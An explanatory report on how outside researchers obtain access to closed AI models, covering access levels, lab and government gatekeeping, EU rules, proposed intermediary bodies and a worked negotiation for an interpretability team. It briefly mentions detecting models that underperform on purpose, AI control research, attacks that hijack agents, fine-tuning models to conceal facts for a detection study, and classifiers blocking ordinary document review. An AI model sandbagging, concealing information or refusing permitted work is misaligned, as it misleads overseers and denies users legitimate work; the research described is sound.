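# Intermediary bodies that negotiate research access to AI models for outside researchers

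## Research access to closed AI models and who grants it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and keep them closed. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model, retrain it or look inside it. These companies, known as labs, keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Customers either type into a chat product or connect a program through an application programming interface (API), which sends text to the lab's servers and returns the reply. The lab can refuse a request, filter the reply, cap the number of requests per minute or close the account.

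Most customers can accept that, but researchers outside the labs often can't. Some want to find out what a model would do without its refusals, some want to examine its inner workings, and some want to use the best model there is for their research. These researchers include academics, small non-profit institutes and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test labs' models and report the results. Much of this work needs permissions that ordinary customers don't have, and outside groups have mostly had to arrange them for themselves. In July 2026 a proposal appeared for a professional organisation that would negotiate on behalf of many groups at once. Whether such a body could help depends first on what access it could request and who could grant it.

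### What a lab can open up

Labs have many options between publishing a model's weights and selling access to its outputs. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines one in which the lab keeps control of the system and gives outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by depth of access.

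The shallowest form is black-box access, where the researcher sends prompts and reads the model's responses. Even then, the lab decides how much to allow. It can switch off the classifiers, separate AI systems that screen prompts and answers for dangerous material. It can offer a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. This matters a lot to researchers measuring dangerous abilities, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The lab can also show the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps testers tell a real inability from a disguised refusal.

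Grey-box access gives researchers partial access beyond prompting, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the researcher's own examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. With log-probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to the word-pieces (tokens) it writes, researchers can estimate how often a behaviour would occur better than by counting sampled answers. White-box access lets researchers read and change the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, and fine-tune the model towards any objective. Labs can provide both kinds of access without the weights leaving their servers, by having researchers work through a special API or on the lab's premises.

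Access can also include documents covering the training data, the deployed model's standing instructions, the lab's own test results, and the design of its safeguards. The length of access matters, because a tester with a week can only run tests that already exist. The fullest arrangement is employee-like access, in which an evaluator works inside the lab and sees roughly what a member of staff would see.

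Charnock and colleagues bundled most of these into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including a helpful-only version, chain of thought, and classifiers on or off | Basic facts about training topics, system prompt and safeguards; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results |
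| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and US government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, with scores and known weaknesses |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the classifiers themselves | Adds full internal reports and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Reading activations for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose; no outside evaluator had piloted this on a closed model by January 2026 |

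The paper suggests that AL1 might be enough for minor updates and AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability. It reserves AL3 for step changes, or for releases that depend on the test results. It judges AL2 to be clearly within the labs' reach already. In 2025, outside evaluators got less time than even AL1 calls for. Those testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The paper relies on public reports, so some groups may have had better access in private. Its scale is for tests of dangerous capabilities and fits other research only loosely; a team that wants a model to write its code, for example, has no use for most of it.

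### Studying a model and using one

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an essay posted on LessWrong on 1 July, is mostly about groups that use models to speed up their own work. One commenter replied that access for studying models is about as important but takes a different form, relying on fine-tuning, model internals, and the ability to write the start of a model's reply and see how it continues.

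Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, OpenAI gave METR the model without its safeguards so that METR could measure its capabilities. That permission to study the model didn't necessarily let METR's engineers use it for their own work, and Nardo pointed out that "access" might mean either. As far as Nardo knew, even evaluators with security good enough for unreleased models could not use the labs' best internal models to accelerate their research.

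Testing a model and using it as a research assistant require different kinds of access from the lab. A tester needs a fixed version with the refusals turned off, perhaps for a few weeks, and the freedom to publish the findings. The risk to the lab is that dangerous outputs or clues to the model's design could leak. A group that wants a research assistant needs heavy use of the newest version for months. It can usually work with a model that refuses to discuss pathogens, and it doesn't need access to activations, but it uses computing capacity and reduces the lab's head start.

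Commenters on the essay recalled that around 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 base, the raw model before its training as an assistant, fairly freely to outside researchers. By one account, a Slack message was enough to get access. The model was good to study, but most outsiders didn't care for it because it was much less useful to work with than the finished product. Labs did not freely share helpful-only versions of finished models, which are good for both purposes.

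### The access gap and its five causes

The access gap is the difference between what a lab's own staff can do with its models and what outside groups can do with them. Nardo argues that this gap matters because AI systems will soon do a large share of research labour. A group with a weaker model would then get less done, however many people it employs, and closing the gap could be worth more than increasing the headcount of outside groups tenfold. The essay lists five causes of the gap, from the one Nardo expected to be most severe to the least. Five months of releases now allow a partial check of those expectations.

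In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, to only about fifty organisations. When Nardo was writing, in late June, the most powerful models were not on public sale. Nardo's best guess was that models of that level would reach the public within weeks, and Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, returned to general sale on the day the essay was published. Nardo also thought it plausible, at maybe 10 per cent, that this would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. Fable 5.1 went on general sale by 1 September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. These releases are weaker evidence against Nardo's concern than they seem, because all three models belong to one line and the concern was about its successors. They also show only which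 models customers have received, not which ones staff have.

A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Nardo expected public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argued that even a constant delay could increase outside researchers' disadvantage each year. If *U(t)* is the factor by which the best model at time *t* speeds up research, and outside groups are *δ* months behind, their disadvantage is the ratio *U(t)/U(t − δ)*. This ratio is constant under exponential growth but rises if growth is faster than exponential. Using figures from the AI Futures forecasting model, Nardo put the speed-up for software research in June 2028 at 2.8 with the best model, and perhaps 2 for a group three months behind. The corresponding figures are 84 and 9 for February 2029, and 1,700 and 84 for May 2029.

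Nardo expected these numbers to overstate the gap, because outside groups tend to work on things that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software. The increase also depends entirely on the assumed shape of growth. Release dates can't show whether the lag is three to six months, because they don't show when staff first had the model.

Nardo's essay has held up worst on safeguards. Nardo expected them to contribute little to the gap, having seen no outside safety researchers complain about refusals, but such complaints then appeared in the comments on the essay. One researcher wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge issue for their group's work on AI control, which aims to keep an untrusted model from doing damage. Someone at Forethought, an institute that works on long-range strategy, had used Fable for about five days and found that it blocked ordinary document review "reasonably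 often". A commenter answering for Apollo said that Apollo had no version of Fable without the strict classifiers on AI research and development.

Another commenter, however, had put about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models through Fable without being blocked. Anthropic said at the June launch that flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all customers, and people who research cyberattacks, biology or AI training will have requests flagged far more often than people who work on spreadsheets.

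Nardo hoped that checks on customers' identities would solve the problem if it ever arose. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described such a solution for two fields. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for all users, and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply through a Cyber or a Life Sciences Verification Program. For much scientific work, Fable performs almost as well as Mythos. It scored 74.6 per cent on a benchmark of scientific tasks reported on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, against 75.3 for Mythos, and the company attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervene. But an alignment researcher whose questions about training methods trigger a classifier fits neither programme. In July a commenter on Nardo's essay could not recall an equivalent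 route for AI research, and Anthropic's November announcement names none.

As far as outsiders can see, the obstacle to using Anthropic's models has changed. In the spring, the model was not for sale. By November, anyone could buy access, and the remaining question was who could use the model with fewer safeguards.

Prices per token have fallen so far, though Nardo expected the market price of the best models to rise as they used more computing power. At the June launch, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A research group's bill also depends on how many tokens it uses, and agents that run for days use a lot. Nardo thought philanthropic funders could probably keep up with costs, provided labs sold their best internal models to outside groups without a markup.

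Lab staff can fine-tune a model, training it further for the jobs they care about, but outside groups often can't. Nardo doubted that this would matter much, because a model tuned for a lab's internal tasks should do well on similar tasks elsewhere. That is reasonable for coding but less so for policy or conceptual work, as Nardo granted. The argument doesn't apply to studying the models themselves, since fine-tuning is one of the main tools for doing so. The commenter who distinguished studying models from using them was hopeful about outside access. They argued that labs will want to rely less on trusting their own employees, so they will have to build fine-tuning interfaces that are safe even when the user can't be trusted, and opening those to outsiders will then take little extra work.

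### Who decides

AI labs grant most research access to their closed models themselves, through programmes whose members they choose and through individual deals such as the access agreements of autumn 2026. Their criteria can be specific, as in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations in more than fifteen countries on 2 June. A successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. An AI safety institute has a weak case for access under criteria like these, however good its security, though Anthropic did name "safety testers" among the groups it meant to prioritise in later rounds.

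The US government became the other gatekeeper during 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, administration officials opposed an earlier plan to extend Mythos to roughly 70 more organisations on security grounds. One source added that the extra users might leave too little computing capacity for the government. On 2 June, the same day as the Glasswing expansion, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to preview certain models before any other partner, with a classified threshold for which models qualify.

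Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The stated reason was national security, and the order stemmed from a dispute over a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains.

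The US government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). DW noted that the administration did not reveal how it would vet organisations or what criteria it would use to choose them. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. OpenAI had faced the same pressure and had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

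It is unclear how much of this is now a formal system. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that a new programme called Gold Eagle let the government decide which partners get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) presents that report alongside the White House's response that participation is voluntary. The general releases of September and November at least show that government involvement has not stopped labs from selling strong models to the public. For restricted models, a research group may now need approval from both the lab and the government, and only the lab publishes any criteria. Those criteria also change quickly. The main hurdle for outside groups was first whether they ran critical infrastructure and then, for a couple of weeks, whether their staff were American. Before the spring,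 Nardo would have guessed that it would be security.

European law comes closer to giving evaluators a right to access. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can follow to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance by other means. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties themselves, including by demanding access to models.

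Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, as part of the full risk assessment before release. A signatory is exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already passed, or if it began looking for evaluators early and still found nobody suitable. The signatory chooses the evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk and experience with such tests, maintain proper information security, and promise to protect commercial secrets.

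Appendix 3.4 of the Code calls for evaluators to have "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind the model's word choices), chains of thought, and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. RUSI describes the Code as calling for "appropriate access" without a definition. Under the Code, a lab may already have to give white-box access, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3 and regard as going beyond the state of the art, but the words "as appropriate" leave open when. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, which leaves a lab some room to argue for less, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat it as a minimum.

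After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than an earlier one. Signatories must publish the criteria by which they judge applications. They may not train on the evaluators' test material without permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

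Those terms are worth citing in a negotiation if a group wants to study a dangerous capability, but they don't help a group that wants to use a model for its own research. Measure 3.5 also applies only to versions on the market, so it gives no access to a model that a lab keeps for its staff.

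## What an intermediary body is

Outside groups with no legal right to access a model have to ask the lab, and most ask alone. An intermediary body stands between outside groups and labs and arranges access for more than one group. This definition excludes a lawyer who helps a single institute with its contract and an evaluator that obtains a model only for its own staff to test. Intermediary bodies range from hired negotiators to grant panels, and they differ in whom they act for, who pays them, whether they can bind their members or the lab, and whether they can refuse applicants.

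What counts as success for an intermediary body depends on whom it acts for. A negotiator working for researchers should get each of them as much access as possible, while a panel judging applications should sometimes turn down a good project for a better one. Funding can conflict with these goals, because a body that depends on a lab's grants risks losing income if it presses that lab too hard.

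How useful an intermediary body's agreements are depends on whom it can bind. If it can promise that every group it represents will follow certain security rules, and can enforce that promise, a lab can sign one contract with the body instead of a separate one with each group. If it can commit the lab, a qualified group gets access without a new negotiation. A body that can refuse applicants is also a gatekeeper, and a researcher it turns away may have no other way to get access.

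### Four types

The answers give four types, though a real organisation may mix them.

| Type | Acts for | Likely payer | Whom it can bind | Whether it can refuse an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Client groups | Philanthropic funders or the clients | Clients, as far as they authorise it; not the lab | It can decline a client, who can still ask the lab directly |
| Coalition | Its members | Members and their funders | Members, if they agree to hold out for the common terms; not the lab | It can refuse a member, but non-members may benefit from terms it wins |
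| Mediator | No single party; it judges applications on published grounds | Government, philanthropy or several labs jointly | The lab, if the lab or the law has delegated the decision | Yes, that is its main job |
| Association of labs | Its member labs | The labs | The labs, if they agree to common rules | Only if the labs give it access to hand out |

An agent and a coalition both act for researchers, but an agent tries to close a deal for a particular client, while a coalition tries to improve the terms of everyone's deal. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from twelve research organisations, is an example of a coalition's work. Each evaluator still needs its own contract. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed with four of them on 16 November.

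### The agent proposed in July 2026

Cleo Nardo proposed an agent on 2 July 2026, the day after publishing the essay on the access gap. The proposal was one of ten ideas for narrowing the gap. Nardo ranked them from most to least promising, without much confidence in the order, and thought none of them was great, mainly because any gains outsiders made might not last.

Nardo ranked the dedicated organisation fourth, behind three kinds of persuasion: talking to lab employees directly, making the case to policymakers and the public, and pushing labs to adopt a policy on outside access. It ranked above drafting such a policy for the labs, improving outside groups' security in advance, and buying computing capacity to trade for access. Three further ideas ranked lower still: having outsiders work inside labs as near-employees, withholding useful research until labs offered access in return, and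 campaigning for a rule that the public gets every model a lab's staff can use.

Nardo gave the organisation a broad remit to do whatever was necessary to close the gap. It would negotiate with labs on behalf of outside researchers, and would know each lab's policies and the right person to contact. It would help clients overcome obstacles to access, for example by hiring a security consultancy if a lab was worried about a client's security. It might also work with regulators or with people lobbying policymakers, and it would take on any other tedious work that access required.

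Several of those tasks appear elsewhere in the list as separate ideas. An agent would spend much of its time talking to lab employees, which Nardo ranked first, and some of it on security, ranked sixth. The agent's fourth place therefore bears on whether the work needs its own organisation or whether the staff of outside groups can do it alongside their research, not on whether three other kinds of work matter more.

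Nardo's verdict on such an organisation was "pretty good, but might be overkill at this stage", though Nardo added that it could become a top priority. Nardo thought a significant gap in access might not appear for another six months, and a negotiator has little to do while the best models are on general sale. But Nardo also expected labs' case-by-case negotiations over special access to become prohibitively slow once AI progress sped up, when a delay of a few months could matter a lot. If so, an organisation founded only once the gap is obvious might not have time to learn the job.

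Someone would first find a skilled generalist and connect them with funding. The generalist would then ask outside groups that need access how much they want such help, and would found the organisation only if there was enough demand. After that, Nardo imagined it "muddling through myopically", making sure that clients had the access they said they needed.

This settles whom the organisation would act for, and outside funding would pay for at least the start. The organisation would have no power to bind a lab. Nardo did not say whether clients would let it sign on their behalf or would only take its advice, and set no rule for admitting them. Small organisations and independent researchers would know whom to contact, but if a lab had places for only ten groups, an agent with thirty clients would have to rank them. LessWrong's *Third-party model access* page, which Nardo edited on the day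 of the proposal, lists as an open question which organisations should have priority. An agent that chooses among its own clients is doing a mediator's job, but without the published grounds a rejected client would need to object.

Nobody appears to have founded such an organisation in the five months since.

### Two proposals for a mediator

The idea of a neutral body that selects researchers dates back to at least 2024, when two papers proposed it because labs were deciding who could study their models.

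*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) deals mostly with published models that anyone could open an account to use. The terms of service forbade much of what safety researchers do, such as getting a model to produce hateful text in order to report the flaw. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Labs' special programmes for researchers did little to solve this, since applicants without connections might never hear back. There was also a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. Those observations came from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that the sample was skewed.

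Researchers have asked labs for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, which usually include keeping the details confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not penalise their accounts either. The technical promise is harder to keep because the lab has to distinguish a researcher testing a safeguard from a criminal trying to get round it, and both may send the same prompts.

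Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI labs issue API keys to organisations that already know the researchers, such as universities, non-profits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that shares computing power and models with researchers. Each organisation would decide who in its network could use its keys. The lab could trace all usage to a key, and the organisation would answer for any misuse.

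This mediator could refuse applicants, and being liable for misuse would give it a reason to. A university, for example, may well prefer its own professors to an unaffiliated researcher with an alarming project. The authors worried more about the labs' choice of partners, since a lab could appoint a few friendly organisations and leave out its critics. They suggested that NAIRR help form the network and that it include non-profits such as EleutherAI. As a fallback, they proposed that labs unwilling to share the decision at all should publish their criteria, answer within a fixed time, give reasons and let researchers appeal.

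*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, August 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, went further. It made seven recommendations to labs and an eighth to policymakers, which was to create an independently mediated access programme. The mediator would vet researchers for work on models before and after release, distribute subsidised API access, and authorise access to internal data and documents. Much of this is research access in the full sense, whereas Longpre and colleagues mainly wanted to stop labs from punishing people for testing products already on the market.

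Harrington and Vermeulen also considered a weaker version, a review board that researchers at Stanford had suggested in 2022. Applicants would submit their research goals, the access they needed and an ethics statement, and the board would make a recommendation. The lab could still approve, reject or defer the proposal. Such a board can refuse an applicant but can't make a lab accept one, so it adds a hurdle for researchers unless labs usually follow its advice.

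The paper expressed doubt that labs would voluntarily hand over more than that. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had been unable to get models before release despite the labs' public commitments. A law might therefore have to compel labs to open their models to approved researchers and limit the grounds for refusal. The paper named existing public bodies as hosts for the mediator, including the US National Science Foundation and the EU's AI Office, because few experts could judge the applications.

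The National Science Foundation was already doing part of this job through a pilot of NAIRR. Researchers applied to the foundation, and labs supplied the resources. OpenAI donated up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for work on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered access for ten researchers, but only for projects related to climate change, and it excluded evaluations of Claude and research on it. A lab could therefore let a public agency pick the researchers and still bar them from studying its model. A mediator needs a say in which research questions are eligible as well as in which researchers get access.

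The safe harbour got the quicker response of the two proposals. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear. This was a change to OpenAI's own policy and needed no intermediary.

Neither proposal seems to have produced an independent body that selects researchers for the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) still listed a programme run by Anthropic itself, which gave safety researchers $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, under the standard usage policies. Under the EU's Code of Practice, labs choose evaluators by published criteria, which is close to the fallback that Longpre and colleagues offered to labs unwilling to share that choice.

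OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, an announcement of 16 November 2026, describes a way to reduce favouritism without a mediator. The company is expanding its programme for academics to as many as 200,000 researchers and is awarding the next 50,000 grants to eligible applicants in order of arrival, so applicants don't need contacts at the company. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators. But the grants provide ChatGPT Plus, which any customer can buy. First come, first served would be a poor way to distribute a helpful-only model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because someone has to examine the applicants, which the lab does at present.

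### Hard cases

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes the Frontier Model Forum, an association of labs, as a collective effort by several major developers to advance safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gave outside tests three purposes: to confirm a lab's own results, to check its safety claims with different methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the lab lacks. In all three, the lab decides when and how far to involve testers, and the tests complement its internal work without replacing it. The Forum presented these as its members' current and emerging practices, not as prescribed standards, and acknowledged that members often differ in what they want from outside tests.

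The Frontier Model Forum lists two initiatives on its website, a safety fund and information-sharing. It does not arrange access for outside groups, so for now it is not an intermediary body. It could become one if its members used it to offer common terms. Nardo suggested one such arrangement, in which every leading lab would give METR its best internal models to help METR audit the other labs. A lab that would refuse to do this alone might agree if its competitors did the same. An industry association is a natural place to negotiate that agreement, but it would represent the labs, and researchers would still need someone to represent them.

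Government AI institutes are harder to classify, because they want access for themselves. RUSI distinguishes access by governments, which want to see and assess a model, from access by independent evaluators and by cyber defenders. An institute that tests a model for its own government is a user of access. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that institutes could also negotiate adequate access for outside evaluators who test for risks such as catastrophic misuse, which mostly harm people outside the lab. Evaluators might then depend less on the labs' money, and the institute would see the contracts and could check whether the tests covered the right risks.

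An institute in that role would be an agent with public funding and government backing. It would probably also be a mediator, since it would have to choose which evaluators to represent, and Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies accredit evaluators. Its weakness is that it may be unclear whom it acts for. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 9 September, a coalition urged President Trump to publish the framework that supports the June executive order on early government access. If an institute's own government gets access first under secret rules, an evaluator can't tell how hard the institute will press for anyone else's access.

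Research access means permission or technical means beyond what an ordinary customer gets. A fellowship whose staff deal with a lab on its fellows' behalf, usually using a funder's money, qualifies as an intermediary body if it secures such access for its whole cohort, such as fine-tuning or a model without the usual refusals. A fellowship that secures only model credits does not qualify, because credits of the kind Anthropic gives researchers lower the bill without changing the usage policies. A fellowship that a lab runs itself, such as the Anthropic Fellows programme, would not qualify even if it provided research access, because there is no intermediary between the fellows and the lab.

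A university that signs for its staff can qualify, since each academic team counts as an outside group. A campus subscription to a chatbot doesn't qualify it, for the same reason that credits don't. An agreement that let several teams study a model's activations would, if the university decided which teams took part. Unlike an agent, a university can bind the people it represents, because it employs them and can discipline a researcher who breaks the security rules. This makes it a plausible holder of keys in the plan of Longpre and colleagues. It represents only its own staff unless it agrees to sponsor outsiders, so a small non-profit institute with no university partner gains nothing.

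## Mapping lab policies and negotiating terms

Suppose such an institute has five researchers, all working on interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. They have trained small open models to conceal a fact and built a method that usually uncovers it. To test the method on the best closed models, they need to fine-tune one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to conceal something they choose, then question each model. Log-probabilities would make the test more precise. Activations would be better still, but the team can manage without them. The lab rules this hypothetical team would face are real.

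An agent working for this team would start at a desk, finding out what each lab already offers.

### The policy map

A policy map is a table with a row for each lab programme and columns for who qualifies, what access they get, who decides, how long the decision takes and what they may publish. It also needs a column for what the lab has not written down. Any group could make its own map, but an intermediary with many clients can make one for all of them and has a reason to keep it current.

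One useful model for mapping lab policies is Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI labs can boost external safety research* (2024), a short list sorted by lab. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4o, and in 2023 it had let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4. Google DeepMind offered no fine-tuning or deeper access to its frontier models. The entries for Microsoft and xAI both read "Nothing", and Anthropic's read "No fine-tuning or deep access, except for Ryan". For a negotiator, "except for Ryan" may be the most valuable part of the list, because it records that Anthropic had made an exception for one person.

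The map by Harrington and Vermeulen is more systematic. Its four annexes cover pre-release testing, API programmes for researchers, account enforcement, and vulnerability reporting. One column describes how each lab selected people. To test GPT-4 before release, OpenAI chose about 50 outsiders based on their earlier research or experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. For its later Red Teaming Network, OpenAI published a call for applications but no information about who got in. An agent can use a column like this to tell a client whether an application is worth the time.

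Both maps are now out of date on fine-tuning access, which matters most to the five researchers. In 2024 many labs offered fine-tuning through their APIs. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it shut out organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training jobs.

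The labs' own pages go out of date too. Anthropic's help page still describes fine-tuning of Claude as a preview on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, although AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability two years ago. Every entry on a map therefore needs a date and another check before a client relies on it.

The labs describe their main standing programmes in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Anthropic runs a separate programme for scientists.

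| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Usually $1,000 in API credits for standard models | Anthropic, on the first Monday of each month |
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Academic and non-profit researchers on high-priority scientific topics | API credits for standard models | Anthropic, in its sole discretion |
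| Researcher Access Program (OpenAI) | People at academic or other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits for public models, valid for 12 months | OpenAI, every three months; credits arrive about 4–6 weeks after the review |
| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | Academic staff and PhD students | API credits and higher rate limits | Google, monthly |

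None of these programmes offers a non-public model or an exemption from the usage policies. They can also be slow relative to what they provide. A team that applies to OpenAI in January waits for the March review and can expect its $1,000 in late April or May.

OpenAI refers applicants to its sharing and publication policy, while Anthropic's and Google's programme pages include no publication terms of their own.

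Programmes for deeper access are narrower, and some lapse. Anthropic gives only "a very limited number" of partners access to non-public models for testing before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models, but applications closed on 10 January 2025. Both companies also run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports of attacks that hijack an AI agent if the attacks succeed at least half the time. Bounties suit people who try to break safeguards, but they don't help a team that wants to train a model.

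Unwritten policies take the most work to map. Anthropic's researcher programme gives no exemption from the usage policy, but an outsider who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can get one. The employee starts an internal approval process and, if it succeeds, the company labels the outsider's account. Anthropic doesn't publish the criteria. It also doesn't explain refusals, which is understandable when it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. At Google, applicants can find it hard even to learn the status of their application. In *How Can I Follow Up on a Gemini Academic Program Application?*, a PhD student in New Jersey reports finding no way to check it or to contact the people responsible.

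An agent fills this column by talking to groups that have already negotiated access. Nardo's July proposal lists what to ask them: what access they had, how they got it, what they conceded and where the talks stalled.

The map shows that the five researchers don't need to negotiate with Google, because it sells the fine-tuning they need. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500, chooses a base model and a few training settings, and gets a private address for sending prompts to the tuned model. One of Google's sample scripts tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team would probably fail the academic programme's affiliation test, but it can pay like any other customer, provided that a model on Google's list is strong enough for the experiment.

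OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closed to new users, so the team has to ask OpenAI for access. It also has to ask Anthropic. AWS lists Claude 3 Haiku among the models that customers can fine-tune, but results on a model from 2024 would be weak evidence about Fable 5.2.

### The request memo

Outside groups that have obtained special access have usually done so through individual employees or small teams inside the lab. Nardo therefore suggests writing a two-page memo that a sympathetic employee can forward, much like a grant proposal that asks for model access instead of money. The memo is for colleagues who have never heard of the team, since the employee may already be convinced.

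The five researchers could open their memo with their result on small models and explain that work on a larger one would show the lab whether outsiders can catch its model concealing something. They could then make a request specific enough to approve: one commercially available model, forty training runs, log-probabilities, three named users and six months. The memo should also list what the team does not want, including the weights, the training data and a helpful-only version. In return, the lab would get the code and an early look at the findings.

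The team would also benefit from a fallback in case the lab won't give it direct control. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal in which outside auditors write their code against a mock system with mock data. The lab then runs the code on the real system and returns the results. The team could ask for its activation experiments to be run this way, since it would never handle the model itself.

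Even if the first person to read a request likes it, several others can block it. Nardo names security teams. The others listed here are a reasonable guess at who else would have to agree, and an agent would check the list with its contacts at each lab.

A lab's security team will ask what could leak. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on the practices of the Forum's member labs, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and weights. It also calls for assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. The research team can address these concerns by listing what it does not want access to and providing evidence of its own security arrangements.

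The staff who enforce Anthropic's usage policy act when an organisation's prompts pass a threshold for violations, and training a model to conceal things might look like misuse to them. The team can give them its account number and research plan in advance, so that they can check flagged requests against these details. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for researchers in general.

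The engineers who would run the training jobs will care about how much work is involved, especially at OpenAI, which is winding down its self-serve system. A fixed number of runs and an end date matter more to them than the science.

Lab managers may worry that if they give one small institute access, they may have to give it to another or appear to favor their friends. The best answer is probably a rule the lab could also apply to the next applicant, such as requiring a published result on open models and a passed security check.

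The government can also limit who gets access to some models, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI said then that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An employee's support can't overcome a government refusal, so the team has good reason to ask for a model already on general sale.

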